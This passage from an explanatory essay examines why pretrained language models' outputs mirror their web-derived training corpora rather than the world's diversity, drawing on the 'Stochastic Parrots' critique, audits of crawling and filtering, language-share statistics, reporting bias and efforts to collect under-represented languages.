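# Why the outputs of pretrained language models reflect their training data rather than the world's diversity

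## Pretrained language models and the stochastic parrots critique

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable a piece of text is, usually by estimating what comes next given what came before. The mathematician Claude Shannon proposed the idea in 1949, and by the 1980s engineers were using language models in speech recognition and translation systems to choose between candidate transcriptions or translations. In Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, the linguist Emily M. Bender gives the example of "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", which sound very similar to a transcription system. The language model helps the system choose between them by scoring which string looks more like the text it learned from.

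Since about 2020, companies have used much larger language models to write text, and assistants such as ChatGPT were built from them. Their answers to open questions tend to resemble what some people would say more than what others would. The usual explanation is that a model learns from text that certain people wrote, certain websites kept and certain filters let through, so its default answers reflect that text rather than humanity at large.

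That body of text is the *training corpus*. Developers gather most of it from the web and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the program takes a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It then adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that actually comes next becomes slightly more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. After billions of tokens, the result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives in the manner of its corpus. Most people never use a base model, because developers first turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, a later round of training on example answers, on human preferences between answers or on rewards for doing a task correctly.

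The text that a user supplies is the *prompt*. For each prompt, a model produces an *output distribution*, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Given the prompt "For breakfast this morning I had", a model might give "eggs" 12 per cent, "toast" 9 and "rice" 1 (the figures are invented). The model learns these probabilities from sentences about breakfast. During pretraining, nobody compares them with what people around the world eat. Many people who ate rice this morning have never published an English sentence about it, and those who do write about their meals are more likely to mention a birthday brunch than an ordinary bowl of cereal. Researchers call this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them *reporting bias*.

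### From people to a measure

The claim that outputs reflect the corpus rather than the world's diversity involves four steps, and writers often offer evidence for one step as if it established another. The first step, from people to corpus, depends on who writes, on which sites, and which pages survive collection and filtering. The second, from corpus to model, depends on how closely pretraining makes the model's probabilities follow the text. The third, from model to output, depends on post-training, the wording of the prompt and the method of drawing one answer from the distribution, any of which can change what users see. The fourth, from output to measure, applies when somebody computes a number from the outputs, such as a toxicity score, an essay grade or an estimate of how a country would vote, and takes it to describe people.

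Each stage can introduce errors independently of the others. With the breakfast prompt, the corpus could contain far too many descriptions of American breakfasts, and the model could reproduce that distribution accurately. Post-training could then teach the assistant to reply that it does not eat. A nutrition researcher who told the same assistant to answer as a thousand residents of Jakarta would get percentages with errors from every stage, and would also be assuming that a model's answers can replace a survey.

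A sample is skewed relative to a *target population*, the people or situations that a claim is meant to be about. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the societies that supply far more than their share of participants in psychology studies. Researchers can compare a model's answers with a source outside the corpus, the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks representative samples in dozens of countries about their values and attitudes.

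### Why size does not guarantee diversity

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as Shmargaret Shmitchell), is the best-known statement of the argument. Gebru and Mitchell worked on AI ethics at Google and lost their jobs there in the dispute around the paper, which is part of the reason so many people know its title. The paper's fourth section makes the argument about representation, and other parts deal with environmental impact and financial costs.

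Google's BERT, a 2019 language model, learned from 16 gigabytes of text. A year later, GPT-3's dataset came to 570 gigabytes, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive with petabytes of web pages. Bender and colleagues argue that even a dataset this large can leave people out. They follow the text from its writers to the finished corpus and note where some people's writing is excluded.

Access to the internet is uneven, so online text over-represents young people and people in developed countries. Developers' choice of sites narrows the group further. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus by following links that Reddit users had posted, and a 2016 Pew survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia have found that between 8.8 and 15 per cent of its contributors are women or girls. Wikipedia's contributors write the text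 that ends up in a corpus, whereas Reddit's users chose which pages by other people went into GPT-2's, so the Pew figures describe who selected the text but not who wrote it.

Training data also depends on who stays on a platform. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographic study by Jones, who documented several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. Jones found that harassment on Twitter affected a wide range of people, including sex workers, trans people, immigrants and disabled people. Those who leave stop adding text, and the platform comes to suit those who remain, which makes it even less welcoming to people like those who left.

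People who leave may set up their own sites, but a crawler, the program that collects pages by following links, is more likely to find a page that many others link to. The paper's example is a community of older people in the US and UK who prefer blogs to the big social media sites and have blogged at length about age discrimination. A crawl is less likely to pick up such blogs than blogs with more links to them, however well written they are.

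The last step is filtering. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to keep the Common Crawl pages that most resembled GPT-2's corpus, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Reddit users' choices of links had shaped GPT-2's corpus, so they also influenced which pages the classifier kept. The filter reportedly removed gibberish, but nobody had measured what else it removed. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus used a cruder rule, which dropped every page containing any of about 400 words on a list of obscenities. Most of the words concern sex, and some, such as "twink", are everyday vocabulary in gay communities, so the rule discards those communities' own pages along with pornography. It also discards pages on which people reclaim a slur. Researchers have since measured directly what such filters remove.

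These losses compound. Suppose a group makes up half of a population, and at each of four stages its text gets through at 80 per cent of the rate of everyone else's. After the four stages, the group has 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, pages for every page from the others, which is 29 per cent of the corpus. Collecting ten times as much text by the same route leaves that share unchanged. The figures are illustrative and the paper gives none of this kind, but they show what is right in its slogan. A larger sample reduces random error, but the problem here is biased selection, which a larger sample doesn't correct. It does include more of the group's writing in absolute terms, which may help a model imitate the group when a prompt asks for it, but the model's default answer depends more on the proportions.

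Bender and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that in US and UK English, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views take up more of the training data than they do of the general population. Their premises do not establish this. Knowing that young men write more than their share does not tell us which views they express, and the filter that drops gay forums also drops some racist ones, because its obscenity list includes "swastika" and "white power". Gehman and colleagues, whom the paper cites, provide some direct evidence, having found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. But the paper does not compare those counts with any figure for the general population. The steps above give good support to a more modest conclusion, that web text is an unfair sample of people and that the unfairness tends to favour those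 who already dominate (the "hegemonic" viewpoint, in the paper's vocabulary).

The paper relies on other researchers' experiments for the link from corpus to model. Hutchinson and colleagues, for instance, found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. They also found that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often, which could plausibly produce such an association. Finding an association in both the text and the model would be expected if training copies such patterns, but it does not prove that one caused the other.

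### Old text and biased instruments

A corpus also records a past moment. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models will fix older, less inclusive understandings in place while social movements are deliberately trying to change how people talk. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they created and updated articles about earlier cases. Models trained on Wikipedia snapshots from before and after these changes would therefore learn different things about the same events.

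In 2021, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" expressed doubt that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with social movements. It suggested that fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on selected text, might work if the text were chosen carefully. Frequent retraining would ease the problem, but only for movements that leave a written record. News outlets tend to ignore peaceful protest in favour of dramatic or violent events, and a protest that nobody wrote about is missing from even the newest web crawl.

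Auditors commonly test language models for bias with automated systems that score text for sentiment or toxicity. The stochastic parrots critique extends to these tests, because the scoring systems can be biased too, which makes them an unreliable guide for correcting a model. Researchers found that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, gave higher toxicity scores to sentences containing identity terms for marginalised groups, or even particular names. A model could therefore improve its score by never mentioning the people concerned.

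An auditor must also decide in advance which groups to check. Most of the studies the paper reviews start from characteristics that US law protects, such as race and gender, and those categories can miss the grounds on which people discriminate in other countries. Better training data for the classifier would help with this, but it would not produce a neutral standard. In the paper's example, men and women differ significantly in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any fixed definition will match some people's judgement and contradict others'.

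This dependence on text also has a use. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Lynch, 2022), a write-up of a talk by Bender under the paper's title, reports the idea that researchers can use the bias a model has absorbed to study the texts it was trained on. A bias score may be quite good evidence about a corpus even if it is poor evidence about people.

As a remedy, Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much text as that budget covers. Developers should also choose deliberately what to include and seek out communities that the web under-represents. Otherwise they build up "documentation debt", where a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. But when OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published no account of how it had constructed the dataset, as VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of stochastic parrots remain,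 say researchers* pointed out. Outsiders who want to examine the training data of such a model have to infer it from the model's outputs.

### Form without meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" belongs to a separate argument, about meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* defines it as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, following probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The reasoning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). A language pairs forms with meanings, but a corpus contains only the forms, so they argue that a system that learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

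They illustrated this with an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes so good at predicting replies that it cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. It handles small talk well. In the ending, which Weil retells in a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine, a bear attacks the other islander, who asks what to do with a few sticks. The octopus has no useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Critics object that the web contains far more discussion of bears, sticks and weapons than the islanders' messages did, perhaps enough for sound advice. Whether giving sound advice would amount to understanding is also disputed.

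The arguments about representation and about meaning are independent. A corpus that sampled humanity in exact proportion, with every language and age group included, would still consist of form. If Bender and Koller are right, a model trained on it would represent everyone proportionally but understand nothing. If they are wrong, a model might understand every sentence in a corpus of American web forums, but that corpus would still be an unrepresentative sample of humanity.

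Bender (2025) also separates the two points in lecture slides, listing datasets full of hegemonic viewpoints as one of the paper's concerns and synthetic text that misleads people as another. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes the same division in a sentence-by-sentence reading of the definition, treating the traces of ideology in a model's language as "a different kind of claim" from its lack of a model of the world, because the traces come from the training corpus.

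In practice, the problems of meaning and representation are connected. Readers tend to assume that fluent text comes from someone who means it and will answer for it, so they can mistake a corpus's slant for considered opinion. A system with some access to the world beyond its corpus can also work around gaps in that corpus. Salvaggio discusses a model that checks a timetable to find out whether a train has left, and concludes that this changes little about meaning, because the model receives the train's state as more text. But the lookup matters a good deal for representation, because the answer no longer depends on what people happened to write about trains.

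### The reply from newer models

Bender and her co-authors wrote their paper before ChatGPT existed. In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls that most people in late 2020 still used language models as components of larger systems. She says the authors thought they were "on thin ice" in devoting a passage to machines that generate text. That passage gave the paper its title and drew most of the later criticism.

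A common reply is that newer models have refuted the paper. They score well on professional exams and reasoning tests, and developers have post-trained them to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers, so word prediction describes only the first stage of their training. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, and add that human intelligence might be "itself a sophisticated version of a stochastic parrot". Years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had likewise tweeted that he and his readers were stochastic parrots.

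Bender denies that there is anything to refute. In the 2024 interview, she said the phrase is "just a description" when applied to a language model, but an insult when applied to people. She wrote in a May 2026 post that it describes what such systems do and is not an empirical hypothesis. The phrase also does not imply word-for-word repetition. "Stochastic" means random in accordance with a probability distribution, so on her account the outputs remix the training data. She does see a problem with the wording. She and her co-authors drew on the image of the bird, even including an emoji of it in the title, and she grants that real parrots have inner lives of some kind. She now thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor.

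In a June 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, Bender said that "stochastic parrot" was never a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate synthetic text, according to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*. This fits her wider view, set out in Bender (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, that "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies, from chess programs to systems that calculate the shapes of proteins. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio draws a different boundary, moving away from the parrot as a way to describe agentic systems, in which models carry out tasks over many steps.

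Bender's answer works better for one half of the definition than for the other. The first half, that a language model produces tokens according to learned probabilities, is a description, and no exam result bears on it. The second half, "without any reference to meaning", is a claim about what such learning can achieve. In 2021, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used test results to support this claim, stating that no actual understanding was taking place, "as can be shown" by removing from the tests the accidental cues that models had exploited. If poor results on cleaned-up tests count for the claim, good results must be able to count against it. It is therefore fair to cite later models' performance on this point, even though Bender and Koller's argument from first principles does not depend on test results.

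The same evidence has little force against the argument about representation. An assistant can pass a bar exam and still describe an American meal when someone asks about breakfast. When GPT-4 appeared, the paper's authors told VentureBeat that their warnings were more relevant than ever, and the model's exam results did not contradict their warnings about the corpus. The argument would be weaker if there were evidence that developers had gathered text from people whom earlier crawls missed, or that post-training had changed the default answers so much that the make-up of the corpus no longer mattered much. The 2021 paper contains very little about post-training, because few people outside the laboratories had used a post-trained model by then.

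## Whose text reaches a training corpus

A page enters a training corpus only if someone writes it and puts it online, a crawler finds it, and the developers' filters keep it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued in 2021, mostly from surveys of a few websites, that each of these stages favours some people over others. Researchers have since measured most of the stages directly. Lack of internet access explains rather little of the imbalance between languages, and more of it comes from what people write once they are online and how much of it crawlers find and filters keep.

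### Who writes online, and in what language

The UN agency for digital technologies reports that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of humanity, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). Use reaches 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. Men are more likely to be online than women (79 per cent against 74), and city dwellers more likely than rural people (82 per cent against 63). But using the internet seldom involves writing for it. Watching videos or messaging relatives leaves no public page for a crawler to collect.

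No census of web authors exists, so researchers usually count languages, which software can detect on every page. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted each language's number of speakers against the number of web addresses with text in it. English accounts for nearly half of the addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries have fewer addresses than would be expected from their number of speakers, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

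Most open training corpora begin with Common Crawl, the public web archive. English made up 40.6 per cent of the pages in its July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset for Indian languages drawn from crawls between 2013 and 2023, puts the English share of the archive at about 46 per cent. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares languages' shares of pages with their shares of the world's speakers. English had 18.5 per cent of speakers and 42.1 per cent of pages, while Chinese had 14.3 per cent of speakers and 5.6 per cent of pages.

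The speaker numbers and crawl shares in the table below come from *M-GATE* (2026), which tests models' grammar and translation in 30 languages. The speaker numbers include second-language speakers. The table also gives a rival estimate for the whole web from *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) | OBDILCI's estimate for the whole web (%) |
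|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 20.08 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 19.04 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 7.70 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 3.65 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 2.02 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 2.15 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 2.23 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.76 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 | 0.56 |

English dominates the crawl, but some languages have more pages per speaker. Polish has nearly twice as many as English, and Czech, with 10 million speakers and 1.15 per cent of pages, has about four times as many. This is partly because many people who speak English as a second language rarely write it. Still, the languages with the most pages per speaker are mostly those of rich, well-connected countries.

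Differences in internet access alone cannot explain gaps of this size. Tagalog's 80 million speakers are about 1 per cent of humanity, but their language has only 0.01 per cent of the pages. That is a shortfall of a factor of about a hundred, while internet use differs between rich and poor countries by a factor of three. *M-GATE* offers a likelier explanation, which is that the Philippine web is largely in English. Some of what Filipinos write online therefore reaches a corpus as English text, so language shares are better evidence of which languages are missing than of which people are.

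Languages further down the list have tiny shares of Common Crawl. Hindi has about 0.2 per cent, and Malayalam had 0.017 per cent of one crawl, by *Chitrakshara*'s count. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) groups Urdu, Marathi, Telugu, Javanese and Swahili below 0.1 per cent. Fijian has 0.0001 per cent. At that rate, the October 2026 crawl, which Common Crawl puts at 2.16 billion pages, would contain about 2,000 pages in Fijian. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have no measurable presence.

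A corpus with only a small share of text in a language also tends to miss the variety within that language. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that the little text available is mostly in the high-prestige variety, so dialects and informal styles barely appear.

### What the crawler finds

The last two columns of the table differ widely. OBDILCI's estimate puts Chinese almost level with English, gives Arabic more than five times its share of the crawl and gives Tagalog about 76 times its share. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English on 49.5 per cent of websites. However, W3Techs counts sites rather than pages, and OBDILCI argues that the rankings of popular sites on which such counts depend favour European languages. OBDILCI's own figures for the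 whole web are estimates, so their second digit is unreliable. If they are even roughly right, though, a good part of the imbalance in Common Crawl comes from how the web is crawled rather than from what people have written.

A crawler cannot enter apps or pages behind a login, where a great deal of Chinese writing is. According to Common Crawl's release notes, its crawler sends a header requesting English content, so a site that offers several languages at the same address will return the English version. The language statistics also have gaps. According to documentation on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, a program called CLD2 assigns each HTML page a main language from the 160 it can identify. CLD2 cannot correctly label pages in other languages, and *M-GATE* warns that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

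Site owners can also keep their text from being collected. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a site. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within a single year such restrictions had closed off about 5 per cent of the text in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, and over 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Crawlers are losing access fastest to well-run sites with something to protect, which changes the mix of text in a way that has little to do with geography.

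### What nobody writes down

Even a crawl of every web page would give a distorted picture of ordinary life, because people leave out what their readers already know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted how often verbs about people occur in a very large collection of web text. "Murdered" occurred nearly three times as often as "inhaled" and several times as often as "blinked". Writers mentioned being late far more often than being on time. Using these counts to estimate how often events happen would make murder appear more common than breathing.

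Colours are a smaller example. Almost nobody writes that a banana is yellow, but people may mention a green one. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people for the typical colours of 521 everyday objects, then compared the answers with the colours that accompany those objects in text and the colours that language models predicted. The models' predictions were closer to the text than to people's answers.

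Bigger models get past this in some cases but not others. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the language models of the time gave better estimates than raw counts for common but unmentioned actions, since a model can generalise from similar cases. But they overestimated very rare events, which made the bias worse for those events. Some facts that usually go unspoken are also written down somewhere. Any current assistant can state that bananas are yellow, because children's books and encyclopaedias include that fact.

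Facts that no reference book would list are harder for models to learn. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on captioned images and found that web-scale datasets had too few captions with the details needed to teach counting, spatial relations, negation or the order of events. Someone who posts a photograph of a match will mention the match, but won't count the spectators or note who is standing to the left of whom. Larger models, more data and more languages did not fix the problem by themselves, but captions from annotators who were asked for the missing details helped.

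Reporting bias probably also adds to the imbalance between groups, although this is an inference, not a finding of these studies. If residents rarely describe a place online, it will appear in a corpus largely through what visitors and journalists thought worth telling. The corpus would then contain plenty about the place's festivals, disasters and unusual dishes but little about everyday life there.

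### How filters choose

Raw crawls are full of spam, menus, error messages and duplicates, and developers discard most of what they download. They also choose which languages to keep. About 41 per cent of the crawl's pages are in English. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that where developers have released or described their training data, it is often at least 90 per cent English, though some recent models, such as DeepSeek's, combine English with a large proportion of Chinese. On those figures, selecting languages after the crawl does as much to make a typical corpus English as the web itself does.

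Many developers filter the remaining pages with a quality classifier. They pick a reference set of text that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and a second set of random pages from the crawl. The classifier, a small program, learns to tell the two sets apart by their words and phrases. It then scores each new page by how likely it is to belong to the reference set, and the developers keep the pages that score above a threshold. "Quality" here means resemblance to the reference set.

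Newer classifiers differ mainly in where their reference text comes from. For FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 3 grade several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a smaller classifier to predict the grades and kept pages that scored at least 3, discarding 92 per cent of the text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept about the top tenth of pages, ranked by a classifier whose reference set combined example answers, many of them written by GPT-4, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Reddit users therefore influenced which pages were kept, as they had for GPT-2's corpus.

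A perplexity filter does a similar job without a classifier. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. CCNet (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2020), a pipeline for Common Crawl that Meta used for its first Llama model, trains a small language model on Wikipedia in each language and uses it to score every page in that language. Developers can keep the third of pages with the lowest perplexity, which read most like Wikipedia, and drop the rest. Garbled text has high perplexity, but so do conversations in dialect and pages of jokes, because an encyclopaedia contains little that resembles them.

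C4 used an even cruder filter, which removed any page containing a word from a forbidden list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 and examined what the list had removed. Only about 31 per cent of a sample of the removed documents were largely sexual. The list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be removed. Of a sample of 50 removed pages containing "gay", 36 per cent were neither sexual nor offensive, as were 22 per cent of a sample of 50 containing "lesbian".

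The same audit found that India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, contributed only 3.4 per cent as many pages to C4 as the United States. Even the English part of a corpus therefore represents some English speakers much better than others.

Quality classifiers can skew a corpus more subtly. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. These articles made for a useful comparison because the writers were all students of about the same age doing much the same task. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban ZIP codes scored higher. The scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary prizes, which weakens the case for such a filter as a way to select good writing.

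Most web pages have unknown authors, which limits audits of whose text reaches a training corpus. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *AboutMe* by collecting 10.3 million "about me" pages, on which website owners describe their work, interests and location. They applied ten quality and language filters that developers use. Some of the quality filters in effect kept or dropped sites according to their topic. Filters meant to keep English text sometimes removed English text from particular parts of the world.

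These three audits covered filters from 2019 to 2023, many of which developers have since replaced. Evidence on current practice is thinner but consistent with the audits. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models, reproduced the harm-reduction filters described in them and tested what the filters removed. The filters reduced harmful content, but also the presence of groups vulnerable to discrimination. In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues (2025) questioned classifiers on technical grounds. Filtering improved models' results on standard tests but did not reliably make them better at predicting the reference text itself, although this would be expected if the classifier had found more text of that quality. Developers choose filters by results on these tests, which are mostly in English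 and about school or professional knowledge, so a filter can do well while discarding most text about everyday life.

Problems with corpora in small languages often start with identifying the language. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) audited 205 corpora for individual languages and found at least 15 with no usable text, including some in the wrong language entirely. Researchers are still working on the problem. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) tests language detectors on web text in 109 languages, and speakers of many of those languages helped build it.

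Pages that pass every filter may still represent the views of very few people. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb-2, a filtered multilingual corpus from Hugging Face, for articles by state media. State media supplied 17.8 per cent of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. State outlets publish far more in Russian and Chinese, but there is so much other text in those languages that their shares were only 1.0 and 0.2 per cent. News agencies produce clean, grammatical prose, which filters are designed to keep. For a language such as Turkmen, keeping more of the available web can give a government an outsized share of the corpus.

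### Whether more data brings more variety

The stochastic parrots paper warned that size doesn't guarantee diversity. Datasets have grown a great deal since, so this can now be tested. In the most direct test, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. Going from 10 to 100 billion made little difference on the usual tests, whose pictures are mostly Western. It made a larger difference on tests of cultural variety, such as Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of objects from households around the world at different incomes. Results also improved for low-resource languages, those with little text online.

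The team then repeated the training on filtered data. A common filter uses an existing model to check how well each caption matches its image and discards weak matches. Such filtering usually improves scores on the standard tests, but here it reduced the cultural variety of the data and worsened results on the tests that measured it. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) had similarly found in *No Filter* that restricting training data to English captions hurt performance on images from poorer households, and that the standard tests did not reveal the loss.

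These results are evidence against a strong reading of the 2021 warning, that extra web data brings only more of the same. A larger crawl does include more rare things, and a model needs a certain number of examples to recognise a Nigerian stove, whatever proportion of the dataset they make up. But proportions still matter when a model is asked to draw a stove and the prompt doesn't specify which kind, and the experiment measured only recognition. It also used image models, and no experiment of comparable size has separated the effects of number and proportion for text.

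In practice, adding more data has mostly preserved the existing mix of languages. Wilson and colleagues examined over 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face and found that the amount of data added each month had grown nearly a thousandfold since March 2022. English-only datasets still made up 57 per cent of the volume of text, and multilingual datasets that include English another 30 per cent. Downloads have shifted away from English-only datasets a little more than supply has. These datasets account for 79 per cent of all downloads to date, but 68 per cent of those in November 2025.

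### Text without a human author

A growing share of new web text comes from language models. Doležal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, applied detection software to newly published websites and classified about 35 per cent of those from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the share was almost zero. As it rose, the content of the pages became more similar and their tone more positive. They found no significant decline in factual accuracy or variety of style, though many people had expected one. Detectors make mistakes, and the web changed in other ways over those three years, so the evidence linking AI text to more similar content is only suggestive.

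Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The translations were poor enough to suggest that machines had produced them, and they made up a large fraction of all web text in low-resource languages. The originals tended to be low-quality English pages of the kind that earn money from advertising. A corpus may therefore contain a good deal of text labelled as an African language that no speaker of that language wrote.

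Wikipedia is the usual model of good text, but its editions in some smaller languages contain many machine-translated articles. Judah (2025) reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition, found that people who did not speak the language had produced nearly all of its articles, many with machine translation. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Since Wikipedia is often the largest source of text in such languages, translation systems learn from the errors in these articles, and people then use those systems to write more articles with the same errors.

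Developers also add machine-written text to corpora on purpose. Wilson and colleagues report that about 40 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. How much this narrows a model depends on whether the machine text replaces human text or is added to it. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on the output of their predecessors and measured a steady fall in the variety of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, which was steepest in creative tasks. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Nature* that rare cases disappear first under such training. Both studies replaced human text with machine text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models do not deteriorate in this way if developers keep the human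 text and add the new text to it. Real corpora are closer to this second arrangement, although adding machine text still lowers the proportion of human text.

### Collecting what the web leaves out

Common Crawl has begun to seek out under-represented communities, as the stochastic parrots paper recommended. In December 2024 it launched the Web Languages Project, which invites speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses of good sites. By September 2025, 67 people had helped add over 4,700 addresses to the crawler's starting list, according to Common Crawl (2025). The crawler follows links from each address, so it should collect more pages than there are addresses on the list, but the project is still small compared with a monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages.

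Other projects search the existing archive more thoroughly. FineWeb-2 supports 1,915 languages, and *DCAD-2000* (2025) covers more than 2,000. These language totals do not show how many people or pages are represented. The projects also draw only on writing that was already on the web, and in the smallest languages they depend on the error-prone detectors and the state-media articles described above.

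India has gone further than most countries in building its own corpora. *Structural Silence* (2026) cites Sangraha, a collection of 251 billion tokens in 22 Indian languages, about 30 billion of them in Bengali. But well over half of Sangraha is synthetic, mostly machine translations of Wikipedia and versions of those translations in Latin letters. The synthetic text gives a model more examples of Bengali grammar but few of what Bengali speakers have chosen to write.

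For languages with many speakers and almost no text, collecting speech makes more sense than collecting text. The African Next Voices project (2025) recorded about 9,000 hours of people speaking 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa about everyday matters such as farming and health. Asking people to talk about ordinary life also captures things that reporting bias keeps off the web, much as the commissioned captions did for images.

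The largest attempt to plan a whole corpus this way was for BLOOM, a 2022 model from BigScience, an international collaboration of over a thousand researchers. Its members chose sources for 46 human languages instead of taking whatever was in the crawl, but BLOOM did not become competent in all of them. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Goldfish*, which *Structural Silence* cites, that BLOOM and a multilingual model from Meta did worse in some low-resource languages than a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. They also trained small models for 350 languages, one language to a model. On 98 of the 204 languages in a standard test, these small models predicted text better than the large multilingual ones. A small amount of text seems to help a model more when the model's capacity is not shared with English.

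BLOOM's defaults may still have shifted. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, asked five models questions from the World Values Survey, and BLOOM's answers were the furthest from those of Western, rich and democratic countries. BLOOM and the Chinese model Qwen gave more culturally varied answers than the others. They were also 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights charters, such as agreeing that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". A corpus that represents people more fairly will include more opinions that many developers would rather leave out. But the five models differ in size and post-training as well as data, so the comparison cannot show that the wider choice of languages caused the more varied answers or the conflicts with the charters.

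## How training makes a model follow its corpus

The mathematics of pretraining predicts how a corpus affects a model's answers. Several teams have tested this prediction by changing the training text while keeping the model's design the same, and their results mostly agree with it. The exceptions follow fairly regular patterns and tend to further disadvantage people who have written little.

### What pretraining rewards

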